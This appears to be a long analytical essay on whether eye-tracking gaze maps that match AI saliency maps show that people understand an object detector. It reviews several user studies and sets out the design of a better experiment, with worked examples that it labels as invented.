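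A researcher could check for this by scoring a random map or a centre map on the same photographs and using a partial correlation to remove the influence of those control scores. If the control scores correlated at .7 with the scores of both the gaze maps and the saliency maps, the correlation of .787 would fall to .58 and the correlation of .531 to .08. The .7 is hypothetical because nobody has published the control scores, but the example shows that the correlations in the experiment could come mostly from the photographs.

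The boxes are another reason to doubt the forward simulation result. Every real vehicle had a box around it, including all the ones the detector had found. A participant who didn't understand the detector would still have looked inside the boxes, and deleting their contents is bound to lower the detector's confidence. The boxes were there before and after training, so they could have produced high scores both times and left little room for improvement.

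Qi and colleagues already had data that could help settle this. In the initial detection task, the same people looked at the same photographs with no boxes and no question about the AI. If the gaze maps from that task were as faithful as those from forward simulation, neither the boxes nor thinking about the detector would explain the high scores. The researchers used the detection gaze to identify the two styles of viewing, but they don't report its faithfulness.

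Saliency maps may also fail to help people who don't already know what the maps show. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) tested two common saliency methods and an artificial "oracle" map designed to point strongly to the correct answer. It found no clear evidence that any of them helped people choose the more accurate model or answer counterfactual questions. In some cases the maps helped people describe the model's behaviour better, but their decisions about individual examples didn't improve. The saliency maps in the driving-scene experiment may likewise have contained information that was new to participants but that they couldn't use.

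A review of user studies, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), found that saliency maps helped more often in tasks about the AI than in tasks about the image. Predicting a detector's output is presumably a task about the AI, so the lack of any benefit here needs an explanation. The review also found that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while features of the explanations mattered surprisingly little. The high proportion of errors that Qi and colleagues built into their photographs may therefore have affected the outcome as much as people's prior knowledge did.

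### A flat score alongside better answers

If the researchers are right that people looked at the detector's features all along, the gaze score was a poor measure of understanding in this experiment. It was as high before training as after, even though people answered more counterfactual questions correctly and predicted more false alarms after training. Someone who had only the gaze maps would have concluded that the participants had learned nothing, and would have rated the untrained participants' understanding of the detector as highly as a saliency map computed from the detector itself.

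This argument depends on the gains being real, and some of them may have come from practice or freer guessing. It also concerns groups, so the individuals whose gaze was most faithful to the detector might still have predicted it best, but pooling made this impossible to check. Entropy was the only gaze measure the researchers related to individual performance.

They could also have scored faithfulness for each person. Forward simulation would require 4,352 gaze maps, one for each of 68 people on each of 64 photographs. With 100 deletion steps per map, the detector would process about 435,000 altered photographs, which would take a little over an hour at 100 photographs a second. Each map would be noisy, but each person would have 32 maps from before training and 32 from after, which might be enough for a usable average.

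### Later work

Hsiao's *Publications* lists a 2026 journal article, *Rethinking Explainable AI*. Its subtitle refers to a gap between saliency-based explanation and user understanding in object detection, which fits the 2024 finding that saliency maps added nothing. The article is by the same four researchers, so it isn't an independent replication.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* tests, without using gaze, whether more correct explanations lead to better forward simulation. The researchers preregistered the experiment, fixing their main measure in advance. Participants also described in words the rule they thought the AI followed, so the researchers could check whether people who predict an AI well can also explain how it decides. The driving-scene experiment has no comparable record of what people believed about the detector's features.

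The driving-scene experiment has no known independent replication. The evidence that gaze faithfulness stays flat while predictions improve comes from 68 young adults, one detector and about 60 photographs.

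## Why gaze agreement and understanding can come apart

The driving-scene experiment is a single study, but other research gives reasons to expect that gaze agreement and understanding can differ in other settings too. People can look at the features a model uses without understanding the model, or understand it well while looking elsewhere. Most of this research examined how people predict what AI models will do, read saliency maps or notice things in pictures. It did not compare gaze with a model's features, so applying it to gaze scores requires a further inference.

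### Sharing a task with the model

Liu and colleagues found that people who know nothing about a vehicle detector can produce gaze maps that are highly faithful to it. This is because they share the detector's task of searching for vehicles. When asked to predict the detector's answer, they may give their own (belief projection).

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) tested how strong this tendency is. Its 631 participants each saw 150 photographs and chose which of two labels a "robot" had given each one. The robot, a version of the image classifier ResNet-50, had labelled 50 of the photographs correctly and 100 wrongly. For the wrong ones, the two options were the true label and the robot's mistake. Participants knew that the robot sometimes made mistakes but never found out whether their predictions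 were right.

The experiment had 15 conditions, which differed in whether participants saw saliency maps, example pictures and the real names of the categories. Bayesian Teaching is the method that chose the most helpful examples. It looks for the few pictures most likely to lead a simulated learner to the robot's answer. The table compares people who had no explanation with people who had helpful examples, saliency maps and real names. It also gives the scores of two imaginary participants:

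| Participant | Predicted correctly when the robot was right | Predicted correctly when the robot was wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation (76 people) | 85.26% | 32.54% | 49.83% |
| Full explanation (66 people) | 78.90% | 43.98% | 55.04% |
| Imaginary: guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Imaginary: knows every true label and assumes the robot does too | 100% | 0% | 33% |

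Without an explanation, people predicted the robot's mistakes less accurately than if they had guessed, because they chose the true label about two thirds of the time. When the categories were more familiar, participants predicted the robot's correct answers better and its mistakes worse. Seven other people had rated familiarity by how well they could tell each pair of categories apart. In the later experiment in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, people who saw no explanation chose the true label 73% of the time, although the classifier was right on only 30 of the 89 pictures.

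These results don't distinguish people who believe the AI thinks as they do from people who believe it is usually right. The difference hardly matters for a gaze study, because people with either belief classify the picture themselves and presumably look where that task requires.

Her predictions may still be accurate if the model is usually right. Suppose the rates in the table stayed the same in a test where the robot labelled 90% of the photographs correctly. People without an explanation would then correctly predict 80% of its answers, and people with the full explanation 75%. The explanation would improve people's overall accuracy only if the robot was right on fewer than about 64% of the photographs.

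People may start by projecting, but explanations can move them away from it. Yang and colleagues found that saliency maps weakened the effect of familiarity and made people better at predicting mistakes, but worse at predicting correct answers. The measure $d'$, which Qi and colleagues used for hits and misses, helps to separate better discrimination from greater doubt. Here it compares how often people expected a correct answer when the robot was right and when it was wrong. Calculated from the group averages in the table, $d'$ is about 0.60 without an explanation and 0.65 with the full one. These rough figures suggest that the explanations mostly taught people to expect more mistakes, and did much less to help them tell which photographs the robot would get wrong.

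Beliefs that people project onto a detector can be true. If people and the detector use the same features, a person who assumes so is right, even if she didn't learn it from watching the detector. Qi and colleagues take roughly this view of their participants. This is a fair point about feature-level understanding, but such beliefs don't help people predict the detector's mistakes. A viewer who relies on the resemblance can't tell where it ends, so her predictions will fail where the detector stops behaving like her.

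### Maps that fall on sensible places

People also use their own judgement as a standard when they read a saliency map. According to *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, they compare the map with the one they would draw themselves to justify each possible answer, and favour the answer that fits best. The paper expresses this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(c\mid e,x)=\frac{p(e\mid c,x)\,P(c\mid x)}{\sum_{c'}p(e\mid c',x)\,P(c'\mid x)},\qquad p(e\mid c,x)=\lambda\,e^{-\lambda(1-s_c)}$$

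$x$ is the picture, $e$ (as a variable) is the saliency map, and $c$ is an answer the AI might give. $P(c\mid x)$ is how likely the viewer thought that answer was before she saw the map. $s_c$ measures how similar the map is to the one she would draw for $c$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily a poor match counts against an answer.

Suppose a viewer is 80% sure that an AI will call a vehicle a bus and not a van. The saliency map has a similarity of 0.8 to the map she would draw for "bus" and 0.3 to the one for "van". With $\lambda$ at 3, seeing the map multiplies her odds on "bus" by about 4.5, and her confidence rises to 95%. If the similarities were swapped, she would slightly favour "van", at 53%. A map that resembles the one she would draw for the answer she expects therefore makes her more confident in that answer, whatever the AI's answer was.

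To test the theory, the researchers asked other participants to outline the important regions for each label, then used the outlines to predict how often people who saw the saliency maps would answer correctly. Predicted and actual accuracy correlated at 0.86 across the 89 pictures. Part of that correlation comes from people's starting beliefs, which the researchers had measured in the group without explanations, but including the maps significantly improved the predictions. On 33 of the pictures, people who saw the map predicted the AI less accurately than people who didn't.

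In an example from *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, a viewer who sees a map covering most of a dog will expect the model to answer "beagle", even if its answer is "grass". Researchers can be misled too. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) reports that its own team, while preparing a study of language models, thought highly of explanations that highlighted the words they would have highlighted themselves. The paper calls this "explanation confirmation bias".

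In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions for VQA Models*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) showed participants a picture and a question about it, and asked them to judge whether a model would answer correctly. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy, and guessing would have been right 50% of the time. People who saw only the picture and question were right 57.18% of the time, and people who also saw a map of the model's attention were right 56.87% of the time.

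To find out why the maps hadn't helped, the researchers calculated how closely each one matched a map of where people had looked to answer the same question. Participants more often expected a correct answer when the match was close. But the average rank correlation was 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong, so the closeness of the match was almost useless for predicting whether the answer was correct. For example, when the model was asked what kind of truck was in a picture, it attended to the truck but answered "pickup" when it was a dump truck.

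This is the same kind of comparison as the similarity scores between gaze maps and saliency maps. Here, agreement between people and the model did not even indicate whether the model would succeed. A user might look at the truck, see that the model also attended to it, and wrongly expect a correct answer, even though the user's gaze map matches the model's map.

The maps themselves may be part of the problem. Ray and colleagues first averaged the attention weights over every head in the model's last layer, and this average may be a poor guide to what the model used. They then chose attention maps that differed more between right and wrong answers, and added "error maps". To make these, they trained a second network to predict when the model would fail and used Grad-CAM to mark the regions behind each prediction of failure. The new maps improved people's accuracy by about 30%, so maps can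 help people predict a model, at least when researchers design them to reveal its failures. A map that marks the truck isn't enough for this, because the model attends to the truck whether its answer is right or wrong.

### A location is not a rule

Even someone who knows exactly which parts of an image a model uses may not know how it uses them. Suppose a detector's response to a van depends only on whether the wheels and the windscreen are visible. Ten possible rules depend on both parts. If we leave out those where hiding a part helps the detector, two remain: the detector needs both parts, or either part is enough. A gaze map that marks both parts fits each rule equally well. But when a tree hides only the wheels, a person who believes the wrong rule will make the wrong prediction.

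*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, a 2026 experiment by Baer and colleagues, shows how well people can predict an AI's answers when they are shown which part of the input it uses. It recorded no gaze and used line graphs, so it bears on gaze studies only by analogy. The 200 participants saw curves with a coloured highlight and predicted how a simulated AI would classify each one. The AI chose class A if a certain stretch of the curve contained a peak and class B if it contained a valley. The stretch was in a different place on each curve, surrounded by random peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the highlight to find it. They practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted another 20 without it.

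For 51 participants, the highlight was always in the right place, so they had as much information about where the AI's evidence lay as a perfectly faithful gaze map could contain. The highlight didn't show whether to look for a peak or a valley, or that peaks and valleys mattered. Their average accuracy was .690, while guessing would have given .50.

Individual scores were split around that average. Twenty-three people predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, which someone guessing would have only a 0.6% chance of doing, while many of the others stayed close to chance. Participants were also asked what pattern the AI used. Of the 23 accurate predictors, 12 named the rule, 9 named a wrong one, such as the overall trend of the curve, and 2 named none. So the location was not enough for most people to predict the AI well, and nearly half of those who did predict it well couldn't correctly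 say what it was doing.

According to the paper, patterns in an abstract curve are hard to put into words, which is a good reason not to make too much of the wrong descriptions. Someone may have learned to connect the highlighted shape with the right class without being able to describe the shape. Coding short written answers is also imprecise, and the two coders initially disagreed on 27 of the 200. We could reasonably say that the 9 people with wrong descriptions understood the AI in a practical sense.

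This reply defends prediction as a measure of understanding, but not location. The other 28 people had the same correct highlights and still predicted fewer than 16 curves correctly. Some of them may have misunderstood the highlights, or made little effort, since the experiment took place online. When asked about the AI's pattern, 6 of the 51 described only the highlight. But users of real saliency maps can misunderstand them too.

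Knowing which part of an image a model uses is more informative when few rules could involve that part. If a classifier recognises horses by a photographer's name in the corner of the picture, a person who discovers that the corner matters has learned nearly the whole rule. *How explainable AI affects human performance* notes that predicting an AI's answers can require people to detect a bias in one user study and to understand the causes of its errors in another. Knowing where to look could be almost enough to detect that the classifier relies on the photographer's name. It is much less helpful for predicting which half-hidden vans a detector will miss, because the detector may look for the same parts in the vans it finds and the vans it misses.

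### Looking without noticing or using

An eye tracker records where viewers look, but viewers don't always take in what they look at. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched CT scans of lungs for small growths called nodules. Researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times as large as the average nodule, in the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* explains that radiologists learn to watch for findings other than the one they are searching for, but the gorilla was not the kind of finding they learn to expect.

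Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while attending to something else. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, warn against applying the term too widely. They require that the object be completely unexpected, that people can do their main task without noticing it, and that researchers measure directly whether people noticed it. Many of the medical studies they reviewed did not meet all three requirements.

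By that standard, the gorilla is a poor guide to whether someone thinking about vans will notice their wheels, because people expect vans to have wheels. It is more relevant to cues that people don't expect a detector to use, such as the shadow under a vehicle or the strip of road beside it. A viewer may fixate that strip on the way to the next car without noticing anything about it. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes six ways to look at something and miss it, and a gaze map alone can't tell them apart.

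People can also use what they don't look at directly. Someone looking at the door of a van can still see, less sharply, the wheels on either side. Her gaze map will be brightest at the door even if she based her prediction on the wheels. Smoothing the fixations spreads some of the brightness to the wheels, but just as much to parts of the roof and road that are the same distance from the door.

Even when people notice something, it may not affect their decision. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, studied this with 19 intensive-care physicians. In a simulated hospital room, each physician assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prescribed a dose of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed an AI's recommended doses with four kinds of explanation, and the physician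 could keep or change the prescription. The AI was fictitious, and its recommendations were safe for four patients and dangerously high or low for the other two.

The physicians wore glasses that tracked their gaze. The screen attracted an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all of that difference came from the recommendation itself. The explanations attracted 94 and 75 fixations, which was not a clear difference. The researchers measured the AI's influence as the share of the distance from a physician's first dose to the recommended dose that the physician then moved:

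$$\text{influence}=\frac{\text{final dose}-\text{first dose}}{\text{recommended dose}-\text{first dose}}$$

If a physician first chose 200 ml per hour, the AI recommended 400, and the physician changed to 250, the influence was 0.25. The number of fixations was not strongly related to influence, whether the advice was safe or unsafe, and it didn't match how useful the physicians later said the explanations were.

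Physicians looked longer at unsafe advice than at safe advice, but they rejected it more often. This makes sense, because a strange recommendation needs checking. A researcher therefore can't treat long attention to a feature as a sign that the person relies on it, since the person may be examining it in order to dismiss it.

The results for the explanations are much weaker evidence. Fixations on them were about 25% higher when the advice was unsafe, but the researchers acknowledge that 19 physicians were too few to detect such a difference reliably. The explanations were also identical for safe and unsafe advice to the same patient, so studying them for longer would not have helped physicians decide whether to follow the AI.

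Other evidence suggests that gaze can sometimes reflect how much people use an AI's advice. In a spatial reasoning experiment by Cao and Huang, cited by Nagendran and colleagues, people who spent more of their time looking at an AI's recommendation agreed with it more and felt that they relied on it more. Longer looking might mean reliance in a puzzle but suspicion in a hospital, so a researcher would have to establish what it means for each task.

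### Understanding without agreement

In all the examples so far, a gaze score could overestimate a viewer's understanding. The score can also be too low, because someone who knows a detector well may need only a glance at the features it uses and can spend the rest of her time on harder cases.

A small invented example shows how much this could matter. A photograph contains a bus and a car, which the detector finds with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and a half-hidden van, which it misses. A newcomer looks mostly at the bus, then at the car, and barely at the van. An experienced user glances at the bus and the car, in that order of viewing time, and studies the van for longest, before correctly predicting that the detector will miss it. Suppose the researcher deletes the three vehicles in the order each gaze map ranks them, treats each deletion as an equal step, and records the average fall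 in confidence for the two detections:

| Vehicles deleted | Fall, newcomer's order | Fall, experienced user's order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Area under the curve | 0.58 | 0.29 |

The experienced user gets half the newcomer's score because she studied the object that was hardest to predict. Studying that object would also lower her similarity score, since saliency maps usually mark nothing on missed objects. But to tell misses from hits, people probably need to examine the objects a detector is likely to miss. Participants in the driving-scene experiment didn't get better at telling the two apart.

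Research on expertise gives some support to the idea that knowledgeable people attend to less. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid a gorilla in a fingerprint that participants had to compare with another. Professional fingerprint analysts missed a large gorilla more often than novices did. Robson and Tangen see this as a sign of the analysts' skill at filtering out what didn't matter to the comparison. The experiment measured what people noticed and not where they looked.

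Expertise can also have the opposite effect. Hults and colleagues describe a simulated traffic stop in which a gun lay in plain view on the dashboard. About 58% of police trainees missed it, compared with 33% of experienced officers. The gun is relevant to a police officer's work, while the gorilla is irrelevant to a fingerprint analyst's, so both results fit the idea that experts attend to what is relevant. For a user who has to predict what a detector will do, the relevant places include those where it fails as well as those it relies on.

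The best objection is that nobody has shown this happening with users of AI. In the driving-scene experiment, the gaze score stayed flat after training rather than falling. Scoring gaze separately for hits and misses would also remove the penalty for studying the van, though it still wouldn't show that the experienced user expected a miss.

### The case for measuring gaze

The alternatives to gaze also have problems. Asking people whether they understand an AI is unreliable. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, the group whose highlights overlapped with the right stretch by only 55% had an average accuracy of .525, barely above chance, yet 37% of that group agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Asking people to think aloud produces richer information, but Nagendran and colleagues point out that talking adds to the mental effort of a task and can change how people do it.

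Measuring gaze avoids both problems because the user doesn't have to do anything extra. This is an advantage in settings such as driving or intensive care, where a user can't stop every minute to answer questions. The equipment can still be a nuisance. The physicians wore glasses with three cameras and carried a laptop in a rucksack, and the researchers had to exclude some other physicians because the glasses couldn't detect their pupils.

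Nagendran and colleagues take the mismatch between fixations and rated usefulness as further evidence that self-reports miss important aspects of behaviour. They may be right, but the mismatch alone doesn't show which measure is misleading. The ratings may have been inaccurate, or the physicians may have looked for a long time at explanations that were merely hard to read. The researchers note that some explanations contained much more text than others.

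The more interesting defence is that people may have to attend to a feature to learn that it matters. A user who never looks at the wheels while watching a detector succeed and fail probably could not discover that it depends on them. The graph experiment offers indirect support. Among the 98 participants whose highlights overlapped with the right stretch by 70% or 55%, nobody predicted more than 15 of the 20 curves correctly, and only 6 named the rule. This may be because the highlights drew their attention partly to the wrong place. But the misplaced highlights may also have misled them about the rule, and without eye tracking nobody knows where they looked.

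Even if the principle is right, it has exceptions. A user can learn from a colleague or a manual that the detector needs wheels to be visible, without studying any wheels herself. She can also notice the wheels out of the corner of her eye. The principle therefore applies mainly to people who learn by watching the model, and to features they have to look at closely.

Within those limits, gaze would be better at ruling out understanding than at confirming it. Suppose half of a group of users know that the detector relies on wheels. During training, 95% of those users looked closely at wheels, but so did 80% of the others, because people look at wheels anyway. Finding that a user looked closely at wheels then raises the probability that she knows from 50% to only 54%, while finding that she didn't lowers it to 20%. These numbers are invented, but the same imbalance will appear whenever nearly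 everyone who learns a feature has looked at it and most other people have too.

This defence concerns where people look while they are learning, which may differ from where they look afterwards. Qi and colleagues tracked gaze during both training and the tests, but they report faithfulness scores only for the tests. Their flat result therefore doesn't show whether the people who learned most had looked at the right features during training, when they saw the detector's successes and failures.

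## Designing a study that could show understanding

The driving-scene experiment left open whether gaze follows understanding, partly because of design choices that another study could change. Qi and colleagues drew their photographs at random, subject to quotas of hits, misses and false alarms, so a person who understood the detector had no particular reason to look anywhere that a newcomer wouldn't. Every participant also had some training, and the gaze maps combined data from people who had learned a lot and people who had learned nothing. A better study would start with pictures that people who understand the detector should look at differently from people who don't.

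### A cue that nobody would expect

If a detector finds vans by their wheels, viewers who don't know this will look at the wheels anyway. The researcher needs a detector that relies on something people normally ignore, such as a manhole cover in the road. She can make one by training it on street photographs in which only the vans near manhole covers carry the label "van". The detector should then learn to detect a van only when a manhole cover is nearby.

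Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made image classifiers with planted cues in this way. One classifier estimated a child's age group from an X-ray of the hand, and in its training data every X-ray from the pre-puberty group carried a hospital tag. To check that the classifier relied on the tag, they took X-rays without one that it had placed in other groups, added the tag, and calculated a "spurious score":

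$$\text{spurious score}=\frac{\text{X-rays that switch to the pre-puberty group once they carry the tag}}{\text{all the X-rays tested}}$$

If 92 of 100 X-rays switch, the score is 0.92. A model counted as relying on a cue if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and label.

The researcher can add a manhole cover beside a van that the detector missed to see whether the detector then finds the van. She can also erase a cover beside a van that it found to see whether the detector still finds it. She should make the same edits with something irrelevant of the same size, such as a patch of tar, in case the editing itself affects the detector.

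A saliency map cannot replace this test. Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical maps. The average score was 0.71 for a dog-breed classifier that relied on the tag and 0.76 for a normal classifier shown the same tagged pictures. The maps therefore marked the tag about equally well whether or not the model used it.

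The cue also has to be in a definite place in the image. In *Do explanations expose bias?* (Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues, 2025), 40 people each completed 32 trials comparing saliency maps from face-recognition models. The fair model had learned from a balanced set of artificial faces. Two biased models had training data in which either the light-skinned or the dark-skinned faces appeared only from the front. People favoured the fair model over the one with the dark-skinned bias 52.8% of the time, close to chance. They chose the model with the light-skinned bias over the fair model 58.1% of the time (p = .005).

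The p-values are consistent with a test that treated roughly 300 judgements per pair of models as independent, although each person made several. The p-value of .005 therefore overstates the evidence that the maps misled people, but there is no sign that the maps helped. One likely reason is that a missing pose has no location in a picture, so a saliency map can't point to it. A viewer who knew about the bias would also have no particular place to look, so gaze could not reveal that kind of understanding even in principle.

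Another reason to use a misleading cue is that people have a fair chance of learning it from saliency maps. Of the 68 user studies in *How explainable AI affects human performance*, 47 compared saliency maps with no explanation. The maps helped in 55% of these, hurt in 30% and had no detectable effect in 70%, with many studies reporting more than one kind of result. They helped most consistently when people had to detect a bias or fault in the model. The review also describes three experiments by Colin and others in which people had to predict a classifier's answers. Maps helped when the classifier relied on a bias and when it told apart two similar kinds of leaf, but not when it confused two species of fox. In the fox pictures, the maps probably looked much the same whether the classifier was right or wrong.

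### The test pictures

Half the vans in the test pictures should have a manhole cover nearby, and half the vans in each group should be partly hidden. How clearly a person can see a van then won't help predict whether the detector will find it. Someone who expects the detector to find only the clearly visible vans will be right half the time, while someone who knows it relies on manhole covers could be right every time.

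The covers should be at least two or three degrees of visual angle from the vans, or about 70 to 100 pixels on the screen Qi and colleagues used, so that blurring doesn't merge the two on a gaze map. A pilot with naive viewers should confirm that they rarely look at the covers. A traffic cone would be a bad cue because its colour attracts everyone's gaze.

### Who gets trained, and how

Chandrasekaran and colleagues had a good way of separating the effect of feedback from the effect of practice. Participants predicted a model's answers to questions about pictures, first for 50 practice pictures and then for 50 test pictures. One group saw the model's real answer after each practice prediction, and the other saw the same pictures without feedback. In the test, the group that had received feedback predicted the exact answer 51% of the time, compared with 21% for the other group. Always giving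 the model's most common answer to the question would have scored 31%, so people with feedback had learned more than the model's most common answers. Only two people per question took part in each condition, but the gap is large.

The van study can use the same two groups, with random assignment and different pictures before and after training. It would be stronger with a third group that gets feedback on the same photographs from a normal detector that ignores manhole covers. These people would also learn that detectors make mistakes and might look around more, but they would have no reason to look at covers in particular. If only the first group's gaze moves to the covers, general curiosity doesn't explain the shift.

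Saliency maps alone may not be enough to teach the cue. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a classifier that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with a saliency map, whether or not the researchers had warned people about such cues. The median fell to 2 only among people who had both the warning and an explanation that tested named concepts, including the cue. Feedback on matched pictures, such as the same street with and without the cover, would probably teach the rule faster. But the rule shouldn't be so easy to learn that everyone does, because the researcher also needs to compare people who learned it with people who didn't.

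### Measuring understanding without gaze

In forward simulation, participants say which vans the detector will find, both before and after training, while the eye tracker records their gaze. In counterfactual simulation, they see a picture in which the researcher has erased a cover, a wheel or a patch of road, and say whether the detector's output will change. They also write down the rule they think the detector follows, as in the graph experiment by Baer and colleagues. Two people judge these answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

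Participants should write down the rule they think the model uses before they answer any counterfactual questions, because asking whether the model's answer would change if a manhole cover were erased gives the cue away. For the same reason, there should be no earlier round of counterfactual questions. Random assignment makes it fair to compare the groups on these two tests after training. The pictures should include a balance of edits that change the model's answer and edits that don't, so that nobody can score well by always answering "no change".

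It would be risky to replace these tests with a mathematical score or a questionnaire. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, gave 166 people with computing degrees one of three kinds of map for the classifier ResNet-50. The third kind, LIME, hides segments of a picture to find out which ones matter. Participants estimated how often the classifier would be right about each of 12 categories:

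| Kind of map | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions about single pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18 points | 37% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21 points | 40% |

Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of the seven mathematical measures, including deletion, but people made better estimates with Grad-CAM. Trust and satisfaction did not differ detectably between the methods.

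The study also shows why a control group matters. Kares and colleagues describe Grad-CAM as improving people's abilities the most, but nobody did the task without a map, so all three kinds of map might have been useless or harmful. ResNet-50 correctly labels about three quarters of the pictures in its standard test set. Unless the chosen pictures were unusually hard, someone who always predicted that the model would be correct would have made fewer errors than any of the three groups.

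### An invented result

Suppose the trained and control groups have 60 people each, and the researcher measures the share of fixation time that each person spends on the manhole covers during forward simulation:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 5% | 25% | +20 points |
| Control | 5% | 7% | +2 points |

The controls' 2-point increase estimates the effect of doing the task twice, so the effect of training is 20 − 2 = 18 points. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval is about 13 to 23 points.

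Fixation time is easier to interpret here than a deletion score, because the researcher has already shown that the detector depends on the cover. She can also check the deletion test by calculating deletion scores for the same gaze maps. If those scores don't change while time on the covers rises fivefold, the test is not sensitive enough to detect this kind of change.

The 18 points show that training drew people's gaze to the covers. One participant may have noticed that covers kept appearing and become curious about them. Another may believe that the covers make the detector miss vans, which is the opposite of the truth. Both participants would raise the group's average.

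### Does gaze identify the people who learned?

The researcher next compares each trained person's change in time on the covers with that person's gain in prediction accuracy. She has to leave out the controls because training raised both measures, which could produce a correlation across the two groups even if gaze and accuracy were unrelated within each. Suppose trained people average 25% of their time on the covers and 80% accuracy, controls average 7% and 52%, and both measures have a standard deviation of 10 points within each group. With no correlation within either group, the correlation across all 120 people would still be about 0.54.

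Skill at the task can also affect the results, since a careful observer may both notice more of the street and make better predictions. The initial detection task measures this skill, and a partial correlation can adjust for it. If gaze and accuracy correlate at 0.50 and each correlates with skill at 0.30, the partial correlation is 0.45. If each correlates with skill at 0.60, it falls to 0.22. A short detection task measures skill imperfectly, so some of its influence will remain.

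A positive partial correlation would mean that people who looked more at the covers also predicted the detector better than their own skill would suggest, so gaze would carry some information about who had understood. But a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the differences in accuracy, far too little to judge one user by. The result would also apply only to cues that people otherwise ignore, and wouldn't show that looking at a van's wheels is a sign of understanding.

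A correlation near zero could mean that training changes people's gaze, but the change doesn't show who benefited. One glance may be enough to see whether a cover is there, so looking longer doesn't help. Noisy measurement can also make a real correlation look weaker. If the gaze measure has a reliability of 0.5 and the accuracy measure 0.6, a true correlation of 0.50 will appear as about 0.27. The researcher should therefore report both reliabilities.

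The correlation could even be negative while the group's average gaze on the covers rises. People who have grasped the rule might check for a cover and answer at once, while those who are unsure keep staring at it. Among trained users, more time looking at the cover would then indicate weaker understanding, and a system that rewarded it would favor the users who understood less.

These comparisons need more participants than most gaze studies have. Qi and colleagues calculated that 55 people would be enough to detect a medium-sized link in a simple regression, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.36. The correlations they found between changes in entropy and performance were weaker, at 0.20 to 0.31. Detecting a correlation of 0.30 with 80% power takes about 85 people, and detecting one of 0.20 takes about 194. In the van study, all of these participants would have to be in the trained group.

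### When "no change" is a finding

To claim that gaze or prediction stayed flat, a researcher needs an equivalence test. Suppose she decides beforehand that a difference of less than 5 points of fixation time between the groups doesn't matter. If the 90% confidence interval runs from −2 to 4, it is entirely within that limit, so she can call the result flat. If it runs from −6 to 10, the result is unresolved. If individual changes vary as much as in the example, she needs about 155 people per group for an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when the true difference is zero.

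Few studies come near this standard. Only 53% of the studies in *How explainable AI affects human performance* reported any statistical analysis of people's performance, so some of the many null effects may be due to small samples.

In the table below, "up" means a clear increase compared with the control group, and "flat" means a result that passes an equivalence test.

| | Prediction up | Prediction flat |
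|---|---|---|
| **Gaze score up** | Training changed both. Gaze may indicate understanding if it also predicts individual accuracy beyond task skill. | Training drew attention to the cue without improving prediction. A high gaze score is not evidence of understanding here. |
| **Gaze score flat** | People learned something that the gaze score doesn't detect. A flat score is not evidence that they learned nothing. | Training had no useful effect, so the study can't show whether gaze would follow understanding. |

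The driving-scene experiment appears to fit the bottom-left cell, but it had no untrained group and no equivalence test, so it doesn't fully support that cell's conclusion.

### The same gaze can mean different things

A gaze measure that works in one condition may fail when the AI behaves differently. In *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of 54 people as they judged whether claims were true. Each person judged four claims alone, four with correct AI advice and four with incorrect AI advice. People made fewer fixations on the evidence when the advice was correct than when it was wrong or absent, although their own accuracy didn't differ significantly between conditions.

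The researchers then trained models to infer people's states from their gaze and tested them on people left out of the training data. One model's AUC for distinguishing high from low mental effort was 0.68 without advice, 0.58 with correct advice and 0.61 with incorrect advice. Each condition had at most 216 trials, so chance may explain part of the difference, but the difference is still a reason to test a gaze measure separately in each condition.

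Sun and colleagues also used gaze to predict whether a person's decision was right, but the gaze data contained little information about this. They report that the prediction was fairly reliable, with an accuracy of about 79%. A model that always guessed "right" would have done equally well, because participants were right about 79% of the time. With data from all the conditions combined, the AUCs were between 0.49 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

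In the van study, the researcher should analyze pictures with a manhole cover separately from pictures without one. A viewer who knows the rule can look straight at a cover when there is one, but may search the road all around the van when there isn't. The same knowledge would therefore produce concentrated gaze when the detector succeeds and scattered gaze when it fails, and averaging over all the pictures would hide this difference.

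### A checklist for published claims

Even a very high gaze score is weak evidence of how well people understand a model unless the study also includes a naive comparison or a separate test of understanding.

1. Were people predicting the model's output while the tracker recorded them, and did the model fail on some of the pictures?
2. Did the researchers change the supposed cue and confirm that the output changed, or did they rely on a saliency map?
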